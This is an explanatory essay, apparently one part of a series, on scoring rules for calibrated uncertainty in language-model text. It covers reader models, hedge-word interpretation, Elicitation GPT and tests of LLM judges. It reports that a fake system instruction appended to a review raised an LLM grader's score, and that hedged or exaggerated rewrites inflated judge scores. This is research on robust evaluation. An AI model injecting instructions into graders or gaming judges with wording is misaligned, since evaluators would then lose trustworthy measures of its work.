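The two small models form the reader. They learned the task from the forecasts of a larger language model, which would have been too slow and expensive to consult at every training step. Band and colleagues argue that a small reader is good enough because reading isn't hard, at least when a paragraph lists its candidates with percentages. A further penalty kept the writer close to the model from the imitation step, so that it would not drift into text that exploited the reader's mistakes.

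For comparison, they trained another copy of Llama 2 7B on the same questions and rewarded it for paragraphs that gave the right answer. Each cell in the table shows accuracy followed by calibration error. The readers were told to ignore what they already knew about the answer.

| Test | Reward for right answers | Imitation only | Imitation, then log score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia, simulated reader | 63.3%, 0.367 | 61.0%, 0.166 | 64.7%, 0.108 |
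| Trivia, human readers | 59.6%, 0.404 | 57.4%, 0.163 | 60.1%, 0.116 |
| Science exams, simulated reader | 56.1%, 0.439 | 54.9%, 0.313 | 56.9%, 0.213 |
| Biomedical questions, simulated reader | 38.0%, 0.620 | 38.5%, 0.389 | 38.9%, 0.342 |
| Biographies, claim by claim | 39.9%, 0.601 | 44.5%, 0.301 | 46.8%, 0.266 |

In the first column, the calibration error on trivia equals the share of wrong answers, so readers were almost certain of the answer every time. The log-score model was about as accurate, but its readers could tell much better when to doubt it. Their forecasts also covered a wide range of confidence levels, so the model had not just learned to state its average accuracy every time.

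The result with human readers is the most important one in the table because the writer never trained with them. If the model had learned wording that only its small reader could interpret, it would have done worse with people. But Band and colleagues acknowledge that many of the model's confidence statements are percentages, which leave little to interpret. The experiment therefore provides less evidence about how well the method works for words such as "probably".

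The scoring rule accounts for only part of the improvement in calibration. On trivia, a comparable model trained to imitate ordinary paragraphs had a calibration error of 0.388. Training it to imitate the merged paragraphs instead lowered the error to 0.166, and the log-score reward then lowered it to 0.108, so about four fifths of the improvement came before any scoring rule was used. On the science exams, the reward contributed more, roughly two fifths of the improvement. It also recovered the accuracy lost in the imitation step.

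Simply asking for probabilities helped much less. When Band and colleagues prompted GPT-4 to indicate its uncertainty, its calibration error on trivia fell only from 0.220 to 0.212. GPT-4 was about 78% accurate, far more than the small model, but it was worse calibrated.

They also prove a guarantee for readers who act on the text. Suppose a reader either acts on the most likely answer or says "I don't know" and takes a fixed penalty. If the probabilities of the top answers are calibrated, acting whenever the chance of error is below that penalty minimizes the reader's average loss, which the reader can also calculate in advance. Decisions that depend on the whole distribution, such as the order of repairs, need a stronger form of calibration, which the experiments did not measure.

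### "Ireland or Scotland"

Each training paragraph was scored on only one question, which the request for the paragraph nearly contained. The biographies are a harder test because the model had to express doubt about many claims it chose itself. A language model scored 500 biographies by splitting them into separate claims, reading off any percentages, and translating verbal hedges into probabilities using a short list of phrases and the average meanings people gave them in a 1990 study.

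The sample biography of Rory Byrne, a Formula 1 car designer, shows how difficult it can be to read probabilities out of hedged prose. The model gives 75% confidence that he was a chief designer for "teams like Ferrari and McLaren", which could be the chance that he worked for both or for at least one team of that kind. Although it was trained with a proper scoring rule, the model then writes "I am uncertain whether he was born in Ireland or Scotland" without giving a probability for either country.

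The sentence may accurately express the model's uncertainty. If the model gave each country 50%, a reader who splits the probability evenly recovers those probabilities, and the log score is −0.69 if either country is right. But Byrne was born in Pretoria, South Africa, so that reading assigns zero probability to the correct answer. Another reader might decide that "I am uncertain whether" asserts nothing, which leaves no claim to score and no penalty for the mistake. A reward can discourage the sentence only if one of the questions is about where Byrne was born.

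The same model's biography of the South Korean singer Uee includes the phrase "uncertain whether she has appeared in films like", followed by two titles. She could have appeared in both films or neither, so an even split would be the wrong reading, although the wording is almost the same.

Vagueness also affected accuracy in the biographies. The model trained only with the imitation step got 44.5% of its claims right, compared with 39.9% for the model rewarded for right answers. Band and colleagues found this surprising and attribute it to a larger share of less precise claims, which are more often true. So part of the gain came from committing to less, as with the broad answers discussed earlier. A model that chooses which claims to make can also leave out the risky ones. It can do neither in the trivia test, where the grader chooses the question.

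### What "likely" and "possible" mean

A grader could replace the reader model with a table that converts phrases like "very likely" into probabilities. *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (2026) pools several studies of how people interpret such phrases. On average, people take "very likely" to mean 85%, "quite likely" 72%, "somewhat likely" 59%, "possible" 46% and "not possible" 10%.

These averages hide a good deal of disagreement, especially about "possible". *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) reports that people broadly agree about "very likely", "likely", "unlikely" and "very unlikely", but that "possible" has the widest spread of any common expression. Some people put it close to zero and others close to 50%, so an average of 46% is far from what many readers take it to mean.

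When a writer means probability p and the reader understands q, the expected one-claim Brier loss rises by (q − p)². If the writer means 60% by "likely" and the reader understands 72%, the loss rises by 0.014. If the writer means 5% by "possible" and the reader understands 46%, it rises by 0.17. Writers can therefore use "likely" fairly safely, but they should put a number on "possible".

Averages for single claims also work poorly when only one of several options is true. Take the sentence "The pump is very likely at fault, but the valve and the sensor are possible." The table gives 0.853, 0.464 and 0.464, which add up to 1.78. Dividing by the total turns "very likely" into 48%, which is surely not what the writer meant. Without the division, calling all four parts "possible" would again beat the honest probabilities, with a log score of −0.77. A reader has to interpret the sentence as a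 whole and treat "possible" as a share of the probability that remains after "very likely".

Language models can do this, but with some bias. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* describes earlier research in which models interpreted probability words much as people do, but their own beliefs about the statement distorted their readings considerably more than people's beliefs did. This is a mild form of the knowledgeable-reader problem described above. If a reader model already rates the pump as a likely cause, "possibly the pump" will score higher than it should, and instructions to ignore background knowledge may not fully remove the effect.

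*Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) translates in the other direction, from a model's confidence to a matching phrase. It chooses the phrase using a 2022 meta-analysis by Vogel and colleagues that places 35 common expressions on a scale from "impossible" to "definite". In the evaluation, a second language model splits each answer into assertions and rates how decisive each one sounds. The evaluation then compares this rating with how well the first model's other answers to the same question support the assertion.

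The method needs no list of correct answers, which is convenient for long texts. But it tests whether the wording matches how consistent the model's samples are, not whether the claims are true as often as the wording implies. A model that made the same mistake in every sample and stated it with full confidence would pass.

### Scoring a text against a reference text

Many texts don't answer a single question, and what the grader has for comparison is another text, such as an expert's report on the same case. Wu and Hartline (2024), in *Elicitation GPT*, devised a way to apply proper scoring rules here. Their example is a university course in which students review one another's homework, and the instructor's review of the same homework serves as the truth. The method works as follows:

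1. A language model summarizes the instructor's reviews of all submissions to an assignment as a list of points, such as "the base case is correct".
2. For each submission, the model determines whether the instructor agrees or disagrees with each point. The share of agreement is the point's base rate.
3. The model reads a student's review and marks each point as "agree", "disagree" or "not applicable".
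4. A proper scoring rule compares the student's marks with the instructor's.

If a student doesn't mention a point, Wu and Hartline assume that the student believes the base rate. This is much milder than giving unmentioned answers zero probability, as Band and colleagues do. It also makes sense for a review, where silence usually means that the writer has nothing to add. Wu and Hartline generally treat an instructor's silence as approval instead, since an instructor would have pointed out a mistake.

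Their main scoring rule pays more for surprising information. Suppose one submission in five skips a step in the proof. For this point, a student's review scores:

| The review | Step missing | Step present |
|---|---|---|
| Reports a missing step | 1 | 0.375 |
| Finds the proof complete | 0 | 0.625 |
| Does not mention it | 0.50 | 0.50 |

A student who hasn't read the homework averages 0.50 whatever the review contains, because 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.375 = 0.50 and 0.8 × 0.625 = 0.50. Listing every common mistake therefore does not raise the average. A student who has checked the proof averages 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.625 = 0.70.

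These simple marks can't express "probably". Wu and Hartline assume that a student either knows the truth about a point or knows nothing beyond the base rate, which fits their data but not the broken machine. If each part causes a quarter of all failures, the best report under this rule names the pump as the cause and rules out the sensor and the wiring. The best report would be the same if the model were 99% sure of the pump.

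In *Aligned Textual Scoring Rules*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2025) note that a text can in principle express more than the three marks, and give "the base case is likely correct" as an example of a 70% report. But they also use only the three marks in their experiments.

### When the reader makes mistakes

If the language model reads perfectly, the method is proper under Wu and Hartline's assumption because the underlying scoring rule is proper. They also prove a weaker guarantee, that a student who hasn't looked at the homework can't score better on average than by saying "I don't know". This holds despite any reading errors, even ones the student provokes on purpose, because the marks the model takes from the review still have nothing to do with this particular homework. Under a proper rule, such marks can't beat the base rates on average.

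The guarantee doesn't cover students who have read the homework. They could still gain by phrasing what they know so that the model misreads it in their favour.

Lu and colleagues state a stronger result, which they credit to Wu and Hartline: the method stays proper as long as the model misreads a student's opinion less than half the time. This seems to depend on the scoring rule. The result holds for the rule in the table if the model's only errors are swapping "agree" and "disagree". But it can fail when the score is one minus the one-claim Brier loss. If half of all submissions contain a mistake, and the model misreads clear opinions 40% of the time but always recognizes silence, a student who has found the mistake averages 0.60 by reporting it and 0.75 by keeping quiet.

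The quality of the reader matters a great deal. Wu and Hartline ranked the students in three courses by their average scores and compared the rankings with the instructors' grades for the reviews. With GPT-4 as the reader, their most consistent version had correlations of 0.65, 0.65 and 0.63. With the weaker GPT-3.5, the first two fell to 0.18 and 0.11.

GPT-4 matched the instructors' grades better in two of the courses, at 0.84 and 0.73, when it compared the two reviews directly and gave a score. But the scores were easy to manipulate. Ending a review with a fake system instruction to score it slightly higher raised the result by 0.10 to 0.14 on a scale from 0 to 1. The proper method also agreed better with the students' overall course grades, although each course had only 12 to 24 students.

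Many scoring rules are proper, and most weight the points differently from a teacher, so their scores can disagree with human grades. Lu and colleagues search among the proper rules for the one closest to the instructor's grades. On a ten-point scale, the fitted rules had an average squared error of 1.73, compared with 9.54 for one of Wu and Hartline's rules and 3.74 for giving every review the same grade. The fitted rule for one assignment gave little weight to comments on clarity and more to whether the solution was correct. Each assignment had only about 23 reviews, and the rule has six adjustable numbers for every point, so the close fit may be partly due to overfitting.

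### Does hedging fool a judge?

Most graders that compare a text with a reference are ordinary LLM judges, which have no such guarantees. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Scoring Rules! Statistical and Strategic Alignment for Text Evaluation Metrics*, tested whether writers could raise a judge's score without adding information. They rewrote peer reviews, summaries and answers to questions in six ways, including padding them with empty sentences, rephrasing them, and exaggerating every claim. Another of the six made claims noncommittal, changing "the method is effective" to "the method may have some merit".

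Some rewritings did not suit every kind of text, so 30 tests remained for each judge. A judge failed a test if the average score rose significantly.

| Grader | Tests failed, all rewritings | Tests failed, noncommittal rewriting |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 18 of 30 | 5 of 5 |
| GPT-5-mini | 19 of 30 | 5 of 5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20 of 30 | 5 of 5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 26 of 30 | 5 of 5 |
| Shared information, word by word | 7 of 30 | 1 of 5 |
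| Shared information, whole text | 0 of 30 | 0 of 5 |
| Shared information, claim by claim | 0 of 30 | 0 of 5 |

Rewriting text to be noncommittal raised the score in all 20 combinations of judge and dataset. On long answers to questions, the score rose by 0.30 to 0.79 standard deviations.

Exaggerating every claim, the opposite of hedging, also raised the score in 19 of 20 tests, and plain rephrasing raised it in most cases, so the results don't establish that judges prefer hedging. On one set of student reviews, rephrasing raised the four judges' scores by 0.09 to 0.52 standard deviations, and noncommittal rewriting raised them by 0.12 to 0.74. Much of the gain probably came from the fluent style of the language model that did the rewriting. Still, these judges did not penalize the loss of commitment, so training a model on their scores would do little to encourage it to make definite claims.

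The metrics in the last two rows also use a language model, but for a different task. The claim-by-claim version breaks the reference into separate statements and checks how many of them the text supports. It then does the same with references from unrelated cases and subtracts that result from the first. A remark that would fit any case adds nothing to the score, because it raises the support for the right reference and the unrelated ones equally. These metrics use Claude Haiku 4.5, which failed 20 tests when it acted as an ordinary judge.

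Xu and colleagues did not test lists of alternatives, but the machine example shows their effect. Suppose the model accepts a list as support for any part on the list, and failures at other machines are split evenly among the four parts.

| Answer | Supports this machine's report | Supports another machine's report | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The pump" | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.35 |
| "The pump or the valve" | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.35 |
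| "The pump, the valve or the sensor" | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.20 |
| All four causes | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |

Subtracting the score on the other machines deducts a fixed amount for each part named, determined by how common that fault is. An answer that lists every part now scores zero, although a mention-counting grader gave it full marks.

In the theory behind these metrics, rewriting a text cannot increase the information it shares with its reference unless the rewriting adds something new. But a grader can only estimate this shared information. If the estimate is never off by more than some amount on average, a rewriting that adds nothing new can raise it by at most twice that amount.

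Passing all 30 tests is also less impressive for a metric that often misses degraded text. When Xu and colleagues removed or corrupted information, the whole-text version failed to lower its score significantly in 15 of 37 tests, compared with 3 for the claim-by-claim version. On most datasets, both versions agreed less well with human ratings than the LLM judges did. Noncommittal rewriting never raised the claim-by-claim score significantly, but it lowered the score by at most 0.19 standard deviations, a small penalty for hedging everything.

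As Xu and colleagues point out, these metrics are not proper scoring rules, because they compare texts with references and don't elicit probabilities. If the model counts every cause with a stated probability as supported, the honest distribution for the machine scores 0, the same as the bare list of four. If the model counts only the leading cause, the distribution scores 0.35, the same as "the pump". The 60% doesn't affect the score in either case.
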